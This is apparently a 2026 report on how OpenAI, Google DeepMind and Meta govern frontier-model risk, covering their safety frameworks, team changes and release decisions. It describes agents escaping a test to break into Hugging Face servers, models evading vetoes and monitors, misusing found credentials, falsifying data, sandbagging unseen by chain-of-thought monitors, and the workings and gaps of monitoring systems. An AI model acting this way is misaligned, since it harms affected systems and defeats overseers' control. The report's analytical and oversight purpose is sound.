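| Superalignment | Controlling systems more capable than people | Dissolved in May 2024, after its leaders Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left |
| AGI Readiness | Advising on how prepared the company and the world were for very capable AI | Closed in October 2024, when its leader Miles Brundage resigned |
| Mission Alignment | Keeping the company's work in line with its mission | Disbanded in February 2026 after 16 months |
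| Preparedness | Testing for catastrophic risks | Split by subject in July 2026; OpenAI denies disbanding it |
| Safety Systems | Safety of models in use; later also alignment and preparedness tests | Under the head of research and safety since July 2026 |

When Leike left, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Joshua Achiam, who led Mission Alignment, became OpenAI's chief futurist and has since left too.

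The Preparedness team changed leaders often. Aleksander Madry, a professor at MIT, ran it first, and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over in 2024. In April 2025 The Decoder described Johannes Heidecke, who was also head of safety systems, as chief of Preparedness. OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026 to lead the team. He held the post for about five months and now works on the implications of self-improving AI.

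In July 2026 Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who took the new post of vice-president of research and safety. Heidecke was leaving after two years as head of safety systems, and Saachi Jain filled the role while OpenAI looked for a permanent successor. Chen wanted safety staff to be involved earlier and more directly in decisions about models and launches. Critics said that a safety team inside research has less power to delay a product.

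In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July and given its work to senior staff in existing teams, with separate people in charge of biology and cybersecurity. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the report and, on 18 August, added OpenAI's denial. A spokesperson said the team still existed and the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement reported to Jain. The spokesperson called her "our head of safety", without the word "interim". The Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

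The two accounts agree on most of the facts. Different people now lead the work on each danger, and Scandinaro no longer runs it. OpenAI's reply answers one worry, that nobody sees all the risks together, because the leaders report to the same person. But Jain, who took over Heidecke's old job, is also responsible for model alignment and the rewards used in training, so she has much more to oversee than the head of Preparedness did.

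### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published its first safety framework on 18 December 2023. It set up the Preparedness team and the Safety Advisory Group, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dates from 15 April 2025 and narrows the policy to "severe harm". OpenAI defines this as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

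OpenAI tracks a dangerous ability only if it meets five conditions. The ability must be measurable, and it must plausibly lead to harm. The harm must be severe, it must be something people could not have caused with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three categories of ability qualify, and each has two capability thresholds.

| Category | High | Critical |
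|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Helps people with basic technical training create a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without people |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without people, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
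| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Matches a superhuman research scientist, or yields a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

High means that a model makes existing dangers significantly worse, and Critical means that it creates an unprecedented kind of danger. A High model requires safeguards before release and protection of its weights during development. In all three categories, OpenAI says it will halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

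OpenAI's second test for the Critical level of self-improvement amounts to a fivefold acceleration in AI progress, while Anthropic's threshold is a doubling. OpenAI also has a lower level, High, that gives earlier warning, but reaching it leads only to stronger security.

Five other abilities are "research categories", which OpenAI studies without setting thresholds. They include acting alone over long periods, undermining safeguards, and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly in a test). In 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework and left it to its usage rules and monitoring, as Fortune (2025) reported. A related danger, harmful manipulation, appears in OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to show how it complies with California's law and the European code of practice.

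OpenAI decides whether to release a model in much the same way as the hypothetical company Larch. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, reads the results of the automated tests and may then ask for deeper study, such as laboratory trials or outside testing. If the group decides that the model has crossed a threshold, it also reads a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways harm could happen, the protection against each, and the remaining risk.

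OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, decides whether to release a model, and a group of safety advisers makes recommendations. Whoever makes the decision also appoints the group's members for one-year terms, chooses its chair, and can decide without the group, which in OpenAI's words cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions. The board can reverse decisions but does not have to approve a release beforehand. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer shares the decision with the chief executive.

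The 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework gave OpenAI's leaders more discretion. OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model with more than a "medium" risk, but it can now release a High model with adequate safeguards. It can also lower its requirements if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection, provided that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI announces it, and its safeguards stay stronger than the other developer's. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the new version, objects that the standard for High safeguards is too vague to show what level of assurance would be enough. This objection is serious because the framework mostly gives examples of safeguards and leaves the Advisory Group and the chief executive to judge whether a model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize"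 the risk.

### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a large site where developers share AI models and software. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers to get information they needed for a task (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The agents were taking a test of hacking ability. The Next Web reports that the breakout went on for months before anyone caught it. Astra was not involved.

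OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Monitoring at the time concentrated on internal coding agents and the largest training runs, which OpenAI thought were the riskiest. The framework had a similar gap, because it required safeguards against misaligned behaviour in a model rated High in cybersecurity before "large-scale internal deployment", which does not clearly include a test.

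The company first stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a limited, safer way to run code, then checked each type of work before letting it resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the wider changes, including a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for the latest models meant for release. Engineers isolated risky work more strictly from the internet and other internal networks, so that one compromised program would not be enough for an escape.

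OpenAI also built a new multi-stage monitoring system. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token. If they find something suspicious, more powerful automated investigators read the model's actions and its available reasoning, looking for unauthorised access, data theft, destruction or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

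OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tests with tools on models at least as capable as Sol. It adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, though the figure varies a lot between tasks. That is a large increase for a company short of computing power, but it applies only to monitored work.

METR investigated the incident at OpenAI's invitation and published a detailed report in late August. Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about rogue agents, and the European Commission has reportedly asked both companies how they contain their models.

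### How Astra came to be rated Critical

On 6 August OpenAI concluded from several days of internal tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had only reached High. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested the delay might be the first public case of a frontier company slowing a model specifically because of cyber risks. Anthropic had limited access to Mythos Preview for a similar reason in April, but that model was already finished.

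OpenAI paused the Astra activities that did not meet its new security rules. It continued smaller training runs under tighter control and extended monitoring to every use of the model with tools. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model had reached Critical. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Some of the answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, which runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then set it to work on a well-defended browser and a well-defended operating system. It found unknown flaws in both and combined them into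 attacks that took control of the computer running the browser and gained full rights over the operating system.

The expert tests are the best evidence because they come closest to the wording of the threshold. Whether two systems count as "many" is a matter of judgement, and OpenAI chose the more cautious answer.

It is harder to say whether OpenAI kept to its framework, which required it to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In its favour, OpenAI had only failed to rule out a Critical rating on 7 August, and by September it had described and tested much stronger protection. However, the framework's detailed lists of safeguards cover only High models. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. Instead, it announced a rewrite on 18 August without giving a date, and two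 weeks later rated Astra using the 2025 definition. OpenAI therefore decided on Astra's Critical safeguards during those weeks, and the same people set the standard and judged that the model met it.

The rewrite, which was still only planned when Astra launched, is meant to cover monitoring, alignment and security together, in both training and use. OpenAI says it will involve outside organisations.

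OpenAI released Astra with safeguards against malicious users and against the model itself acting without permission. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably, put classifiers around it, and made it more cautious with accounts that look risky. Monitors now also check the model's reasoning and actions whenever a customer uses it with tools, and they can stop a task. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may then review the action and continue, while in the API the task ends. OpenAI warned that the monitors would sometimes interrupt harmless work, especially long tasks.

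OpenAI gave its staff similar protection. It encrypted the saved versions of Astra, required alignment tests for internal use, and limited access at first before offering the model widely as a coding agent.

In the argument about Preparedness, the delay counts against the idea that nobody was left to call for caution, because OpenAI slowed a valuable model only weeks after the reorganisation. The Next Web notes, though, that OpenAI has not said who made the decision.

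### The test results for Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model Critical for cybersecurity, High for biology and chemistry, and below High for self-improvement. Most of its safety results are much better than those of GPT-5.6 Sol. The first row below comes from *Path to Astra*, and the others from the system card. OpenAI ran these tests without some or all of the outer safeguards that protect the released model.

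| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused attempts to get forbidden help with hacking | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to get round a veto from an automated reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Tried to get round a warning or an access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted system instead of doing its assigned hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused an unwanted outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
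| Serious misbehaviour flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |
| Changed its written reasoning as instructed (750–1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |

OpenAI planted the system to check whether its models would repeat the Hugging Face incident. Its evaluators took the hardest problems from the test the escaped agents had been taking and hid an easier target in the surrounding infrastructure. Sol went after that target in more than half of its attempts. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of its attempts. OpenAI did not train Astra on copies of this test, but it did penalise cheating in other tasks.

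In the simulated coding tasks, which are closer to everyday use, OpenAI replayed its own employees' past requests and let each model take the next turn. In one of the 34 cases flagged as serious for Astra, the model found a secret key in a running service and used it to read Slack messages, although the user had only asked it to investigate duplicate notifications. In another, it changed a script that protected the live system so that it could install unreviewed code. Such cases occur in fewer than one in a thousand tasks, but OpenAI's staff give these agents a great many tasks.

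Two outside organisations gave reasons for caution about the good results. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) simulated difficult hacking tests in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the test in 60 of 499 attempts. It submitted malicious code to simulated open-source projects and invented identities to win the developers' trust. An explicit ban reduced this to 2 in 500. Astra often suspected that the environment was simulated, and AISI does not yet know whether Astra would do the same in a real one.

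Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 attempts at a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But in 41% of samples at a high effort setting and 51% at the highest, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it was probably being tested. Apollo had only three days for the work, and it concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

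On 9 September OpenAI expanded the card's account of these limits, adding that the absence of failures in its tests does not show that Astra is reliable elsewhere. In one useful check, OpenAI removed the coding tasks in which either model showed signs of suspecting a test, and Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

The last row of the table shows a problem for OpenAI's monitoring, because monitors get a lot of information from a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. Astra writes less of it, leaves out incriminating details more often, and can shape it on request. In one example it solved a physics problem while alternating capital and small letters throughout its reasoning, as instructed. It also needs written reasoning less. AISI measures the difficulty of the mathematics problems a model can solve without written reasoning as a time horizon,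 which is roughly how long a person would need for problems the model gets right half the time. The time horizon rose from 3.6 minutes for Sol to 30.9 minutes for Astra, though AISI warned that some of the problems may have been in the training data.

OpenAI then told both models to do badly in a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that this was deliberate. A monitor reading only the chain of thought caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's. The company admits that it probably could not reliably catch a model that secretly underperformed. Every rating under the framework begins with test scores, so a model that hid its abilities could stay below a threshold without triggering the safeguards tied to it.

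OpenAI released Astra anyway, and some evidence supports that decision. Astra hid things mainly when evaluators told it to, and it broke fewer rules than Sol when they did not. In one exception, OpenAI told Astra to attack the planted system and merely mentioned that a monitor would read its reasoning, and Astra wrote much less reasoning. A monitor that saw Astra's actions as well as its reasoning caught every attack on that system. In another experiment, Astra could not hide the long reasoning that difficult mathematics requires, which suggests that complicated plans would leave traces. OpenAI says it will not accept a further decline beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model is aligned, and it has promised details.

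In the biology tests, Astra's safety training hid some of its knowledge. It refused so many questions in one test of practical laboratory skill that it scored 63%, below the experts' 80%. OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, which raised the score to 90%. This gives an upper limit on what the model knows and is a sensible precaution against underestimating it. On a set of virology problems, Astra scored 56% even before that adjustment, well above OpenAI's expert benchmark of 31%. Astra exceeded the benchmarks on three of the four tests for High and none of the four for Critical, so OpenAI kept the High rating.

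### Three dismissals and a resignation

On 9 October OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It said an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information and a "significant breach of trust", as quoted in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026).

The researchers had published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak wrote that the company's stated reason for dismissing him was his communication with METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face incident, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. The letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes that OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety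 above its near-term interests. According to ABC News, OpenAI answered that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what information the researchers had mishandled or how.

Without those details, outsiders cannot tell which account is right. A company may have good reasons to protect secrets even from an evaluator it has invited, but OpenAI depends on such evaluators to make its safety claims believable. The three researchers fear that the dismissals have discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors work inside the company, and to preserve its ability to monitor frontier models, an ability that had declined with Astra.

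According to "OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns..." (Digital Market Reports, October 2026), David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

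## Google DeepMind and the Gemini and Gemma models

Google DeepMind is a division of Google, and its safety work draws on Google's security engineers, lawyers and policy staff as well as its own researchers. It makes the hosted Gemini and open-weight Gemma model families. The division's leadership changed in August 2026, shortly before Google moved a team of about 90 people out of the division. Google DeepMind released two flagship models four weeks apart in October and November.

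### Gemini 4 and Gemma

Gemini 4 arrived late. Mills (2026), in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, recalls that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had said the next major model would come in June. Most observers expected this to be Gemini 3.5 Pro, which never came out. According to Axios, poor morale at Google DeepMind contributed to the delay. Google kept releasing its smaller, cheaper Flash models while OpenAI and Anthropic moved ahead.

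On 30 September Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity defenders through the Fairwind Program (Kovacs, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, 2026). Google said Argon had already found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide. The company also took part in the US government's voluntary pre-release process. Everyone else got access on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026).

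Gemini 4 Carbon was released the same way two weeks later. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, called it Google's strongest model, with state-of-the-art abilities in cybersecurity and long tasks. It beat Claude Opus 5.5 on a key index, according to Constantin (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*. Selected defenders had access to both Gemini 4 models for 13 days before general release. That gives them a head start in finding flaws, though 13 days is not long for a hospital to test and install a fix.

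Google describes the Gemma models as lightweight. The model card for the current generation, Gemma 4, is dated 2 April 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* lists the licence as Apache 2.0, which lets people use, alter and redistribute the model, even commercially. All the Gemma 4 models handle text and images, and some also handle audio.

### What Google publishes with a model

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in early 2025 without a model card, Google's term for a system card. At the 2024 Seoul summit, it had promised to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations and to be open about its risk assessments. On 2 April, a Google DeepMind spokesperson said that the model had been tested before release and that more safety information was "forthcoming" (Fortune, 2025), but Google had still not published a card a week later.

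Google DeepMind was more open about the next generation. In November 2025 it published the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), which it said contained more essential information than its earlier cards. It also published a separate report on the tests required by its safety framework. A card summarises the results, while a framework report also explains which scenarios the evaluators considered and how they reasoned about them.

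Gemini 3.1 Pro followed in February 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes it as the "next iteration" of the Gemini 3 series and Google's most advanced model for complex tasks. But in mid-2026, Google DeepMind's frontier safety page listed a full safety report only for Gemini 3 Pro, which suggests that 3.1 Pro had a model card but no full report of its own.

The current safety framework, published two months after Gemini 3.1 Pro, sets out when a new version needs a full assessment. Google normally assesses a new frontier model before anyone outside the company uses it. Two versions count as the same model if their abilities come mainly from the same original training run. When staff finish a later version, they compare its size, input types and benchmark scores with those of the last fully assessed version. They repeat the full assessment only if the new version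 is meaningfully more capable and the improvement could undermine the earlier case that the risk was acceptable.

This saves a lot of work on minor updates. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), for example, describes a model based on Gemini 3.6 Flash, whose card is dated only three weeks earlier. Small improvements should still trigger a new assessment eventually, because staff compare each version with the last one they fully assessed rather than with the last release.

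Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages and covers misuse, the strength of the safeguards, loss of control, the model's alignment and independent outside testing. It also considers whether Argon recognised when it was being tested on biological and chemical weapons and deliberately did badly. On the day of general release, Google also published a shorter public account, Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026).

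The dates of the cards below come from Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, which gives the latest update of each.

| Model | Model card dated | Separate safety report |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | Yes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | None listed in mid-2026 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | None listed in mid-2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October 2026 | Yes |

Carbon is missing from that list, but the newest entry is from 5 November, when only defenders had access to the model. The kind of assessment Carbon received matters because Google considers it stronger than Argon, particularly in cybersecurity, so Argon's results cannot simply be applied to it.

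### Safety work inside a large company

Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis stepped down as CEO in August after model delays and several prominent departures, according to Nolan's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Google Shakes up AI Division as DeepMind Chief Shifts Role* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the division's chief technology officer and chief AI architect, became its senior vice-president.

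Later that month Google was preparing to move its AI responsibility team, about 90 people, from Google DeepMind to the global affairs organisation. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that the move would bring the team closer to the company's lobbying and public policy work. Some employees worried that the team would become less independent and less able to spot risks and cybersecurity threats in new models.

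OpenAI had just done nearly the opposite by putting its safety teams under a research executive. Google's team is now somewhat more separate from the people building the models, but it belongs to a department that also argues for the company's interests. It may also have to work harder to get access to unfinished models.

Belonging to Google probably helps Google DeepMind protect its model weights. The division relies on Google's shared security infrastructure, which the company tests with simulated break-ins, and on its Secure AI Framework, a set of security principles covering everything from training data to finished applications.

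In April 2025 Google DeepMind said it had an AGI Safety Council, led by company co-founder Shane Legg, which recommended safety measures for very advanced AI. It also had a Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviewed projects against Google's AI principles and was chaired by Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, who led responsibility work. The current framework names neither council. It leaves decisions to "the appropriate governance function" without identifying its members or chair.

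### The Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind published the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul commitments. The latest version, 3.1, dates from 17 April 2026. Its main capability thresholds, called critical capability levels, mark the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm.

| Danger | Critical capability level | Recommended security level |
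|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Cyberattacks | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, adding expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
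| Acceleration of AI research | Has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | 3 |
| Automation of AI research | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | 4 |

Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. A model can therefore cross a level by making an attack more likely, even without making it more destructive. Nobody can calculate expected harm precisely. Google DeepMind's framework report on Gemini 3 Pro calls its estimates for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons "highly uncertain", because there is little historical data on such attacks.

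The security levels follow the RAND scale that Anthropic also uses. Google added Level 2+ to protect model weights from insiders and well-funded non-state attackers. It recommends all these levels to the whole industry and thinks they will achieve little unless everyone adopts them. Google may accept weaker security for its own model if that security at least matches what other developers give similar models. It may also publish the weights of a model that has crossed a critical level if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks, a clause that could one day matter for Gemma. For now, Google can run its shorter comparison on models behind the frontier to see whether they need a full assessment.

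Google checks whether a model has reached a critical level by running early warning evaluations, which are built around particular ways of causing harm. Evaluators use tools and extra computing time to elicit the model's full abilities. They don't run the full set of evaluations continuously, so they also set an alert threshold somewhat below each critical level so that a model should not cross that level unnoticed between assessments.

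When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff examine how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response plan. The plan usually involves stronger safeguards, but if staff conclude that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, they can move the alert threshold instead. This is reasonable because an early test may turn out to be too easy, but it also means that the only response to an alert can be a new threshold.

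A model that crosses a critical level needs a safety case, a written argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The governance function must accept this argument before external release. When assessing misuse risks, it may consider whether a competitor's model is just as capable and less well protected, in which case Google's would add little danger. Anthropic and OpenAI have made similar allowances for competitors.

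For small releases to trusted testers, Google can skip the full assessment if the governance function decides that the remaining risk would be acceptable even if the model had crossed a threshold. A restricted release like the one to the Fairwind defenders could qualify.

### Manipulation, misalignment and internal use

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in 2025, while Google has kept a critical level for manipulation. Google calls the level exploratory because research on severe harm from manipulation has only just begun. The manipulation assessment takes up about eleven pages of the Argon report, compared with two for the cybersecurity assessment.

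Version 3.1 also introduced two tracked capability levels, which are lower thresholds for harm that would be significant but not severe. One concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The other concerns misalignment and covers situational awareness, the ability to discover and use details of how and where the model is running, and stealth, the ability to get round basic oversight. A model reaches the misalignment level when Google can no longer rule out that, without further safeguards, the model could significantly undermine human control.

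Google must then periodically assess the danger, including from the model's use inside the company. If internal use looks too risky, Google adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's chain of thought. OpenAI found that Astra could shape its written reasoning on request, which suggests that this monitoring may become less effective as models improve.

Google requires safeguards against misuse only for external release, because it considers its background checks and access limits sufficient for its own staff. Safeguards against misalignment and runaway AI research also apply to "high-risk" internal uses, such as building security infrastructure or automating AI research.

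Google's staff had been using Argon for weeks before its launch. Tulsee Doshi, who leads Gemini products, told Mills that many relied on it for their hardest coding and research problems. The framework requires a full assessment before the first external release, so internal use can begin earlier. It is also unclear when helping a researcher becomes automating research, and Google itself decides that.

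Google's promise to warn governments is heavily qualified. If a model has reached a critical level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", the company "aims" to share relevant information with the appropriate authorities where this would make frontier AI safer. The information may include test results and plans for reducing the risk, subject to confidentiality. Google sets no deadline for sharing it. The promise doesn't cover a model whose risk Google considers mitigated, even if the model has crossed a critical level.

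### Argon and the automation of AI research

Argon's assessment for AI research is an example of the framework in practice. The danger is that AI could speed up its own development until society can no longer manage the risks. A model that could do this would also be worth stealing, since a thief with enough computing power could use it to build even more capable models.

For most dangers, evaluators must assume that outsiders will try harder than they did to draw out a model's abilities. Google reasons that AI research is different, because no outside group is likely to put much more effort into it than Google does. Google can therefore look at its own research progress as well as test scores, since it should notice if a model were transforming AI research.

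In assessing Argon, Google DeepMind found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. The model therefore falls short of the acceleration level, which requires a substantial increase in the speed of AI progress. Google DeepMind also found that some parts of the work were becoming automated, but people were still involved. Argon therefore falls short of the automation level, which requires a model to replace a whole team.

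Under the framework, if a model is below every threshold for a given danger, that risk counts as acceptable and Google doesn't need to write a safety case for it. If Argon had reached the acceleration level, Google would have had to write a safety case, show that its safeguards were adequate for both release and high-risk internal use, and either provide level 3 security or explain why less was enough. Google opened Argon to the public the same month.

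The method is sensible, but the threshold is vague because Google, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, gives no figure for how much faster AI progress must become. A model reaches the acceleration level only after people have used it to speed up AI progress, so any earlier warning has to come from the alert threshold. Google's automation level may be stricter on the company than Anthropic's, which requires a model to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research staff. If "any team" in Google's wording means a single team, a model could reach Google's level much sooner.

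### Who can stop a release

In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute wrote that at Google DeepMind it "remains unclear which internal body can halt deployment independently of executive leadership". The institute asked the company to establish clear decision-making authority, appoint an executive risk officer and arrange an independent audit.

Google maintains that the necessary structure exists and works. In its framework, it describes its internal governance as "well-established and comprehensive", with clearly defined responsibilities, legal, compliance and safety reviews, and procedures for escalating problems. Google may well follow all of these procedures, but the institute is asking who makes the final decision. Even a fully implemented framework could leave that decision to the executives who want to release the model, and escalating a problem brings it closer to them.

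Anthropic and OpenAI also give their chief executives a large say, but they publish who advises and who decides. Google's framework does not specify who belongs to the governance function, whom it reports to or whether an executive can overrule it. The complaint is therefore a fair criticism of what Google has published, but such a body may still exist.

Google's record also doesn't show whether anyone there could delay or stop a release against its leaders' wishes. It held Argon and Carbon back from the public for 13 days each for security reasons, but its leaders may have supported those delays. It never released Gemini 3.5 Pro, but there is no public evidence that safety staff stopped it.

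The institute's evidence ends on 3 June, before the August reorganisation. By then Hassabis had said he would support a pause in frontier development, though the institute noted that all such statements from company leaders depended on many developers in several countries stopping together. He no longer runs the division, and the framework contains no commitment to pause training. It calls only for adequate security when a model that has crossed a critical level is developed further.

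## Meta and the Llama and Muse models

Unlike Google, Meta names the officials who decide whether to release a model. One of them, chief AI officer Alexandr Wang, also runs the laboratory that builds the models. In April 2026 that laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, and kept the weights private, although Meta had published the weights of its Llama models for years. Meta replaced its safety framework in the same week. The new framework covers more dangers but omits the old rule that Meta must stop developing a model at the highest level of risk.

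### From Llama to Muse

Llama had a middling reception from users and in independent rankings, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Meta formed Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025 to start again, and Muse Spark was the lab's first public model. Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, called it a bellwether for chief executive Mark Zuckerberg's multibillion-dollar AI effort. Muse Spark led in some health and multimodal tests but fell short in coding and agentic work, according to *Life After Llama*. At the launch, Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would also include open-source models.

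The first of these, Muse Glimmer, came out in August. Davison's *Meta launches open AI model* (2026) reported that it can run on a home computer with a single graphics processor. Muse Spark Open followed in October and is about 27 times larger. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) presents it as a model for coding and agentic work that runs on a powerful desktop computer. It is available from Hugging Face, cloud platforms and API providers, according to Free Press Journal's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* (2026).

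| Model | Released (2026) | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 8 April | Hosted, in the Meta AI assistant |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 July | Hosted |
| Muse Glimmer | August | Open-weight (30 billion weights) |
| Muse Wonder | By October | Hosted |
| Muse Spark Open | 15 October | Open-weight (816 billion weights) |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | By November | Hosted |

Muse Wonder is probably Meta's flagship. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) describes Muse Wonder as more advanced than Muse Spark Open and reports that Meta wants to keep it proprietary. Wang cited security and performance as reasons.

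Meta's own tests support the security argument. On a set of practical virology problems, the first Muse Spark scored 49.7%, while Llama 4 Maverick, an older open-weight model, scored 26.1%. Publishing the weights of a Muse model could therefore release a much larger amount of dangerous knowledge than publishing Llama's did. Meta also wants to win customers. Fortune (2026) reported that when Meta released Muse Spark 1.1, Zuckerberg said the company was concentrating on strong models "at very low cost".

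### Safety teams and decisions

Two teams wrote the safety report on Muse Spark. One, in Superintelligence Labs, combines preparedness, alignment and red teaming (attacking the company's own models to find weaknesses). The other is the AI security team.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* makes the Director of Alignment and Risk responsible for risk assessments, safety reports and the framework itself. The chief AI officer supervises the director and must provide enough staff, money and computing power. The framework does not set out the reporting lines below the director.

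Meta had a Responsible AI team until November 2023, when it broke up the team and moved most of the staff to generative AI products. Meta's older research laboratory, Fundamental AI Research (FAIR), lost staff when the company cut about 600 AI jobs in October 2025, but the framework still lists it among the groups that develop AI.

The chief AI officer and the director together decide how dangerous a model is before safeguards are applied. The framework is less clear about who approves a release. One passage lets either of them do it, while another requires the chief AI officer's approval. Nothing in the framework gives the director a veto. Reviewers from other departments join in "as needed", whereas OpenAI has a standing advisory group. The board oversees compliance but has no stated part in individual releases.

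### The Advanced AI Scaling Framework

Version 2 of the framework, dated 7 April 2026, replaced the Frontier AI Framework of 3 February 2025. Meta begins with a catastrophe it wants to prevent, works out how an AI model could help bring it about, and then tests for the abilities this would require. A catastrophe qualifies only if there is a plausible path to it, the harm would be devastating, people could not cause it in the same way without general-purpose AI, and its effects would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

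The framework covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and, for the first time, loss of control. Meta is also studying nuclear and radiological risks and AI that operates machines such as drones, but considers the tests for these too immature to use.

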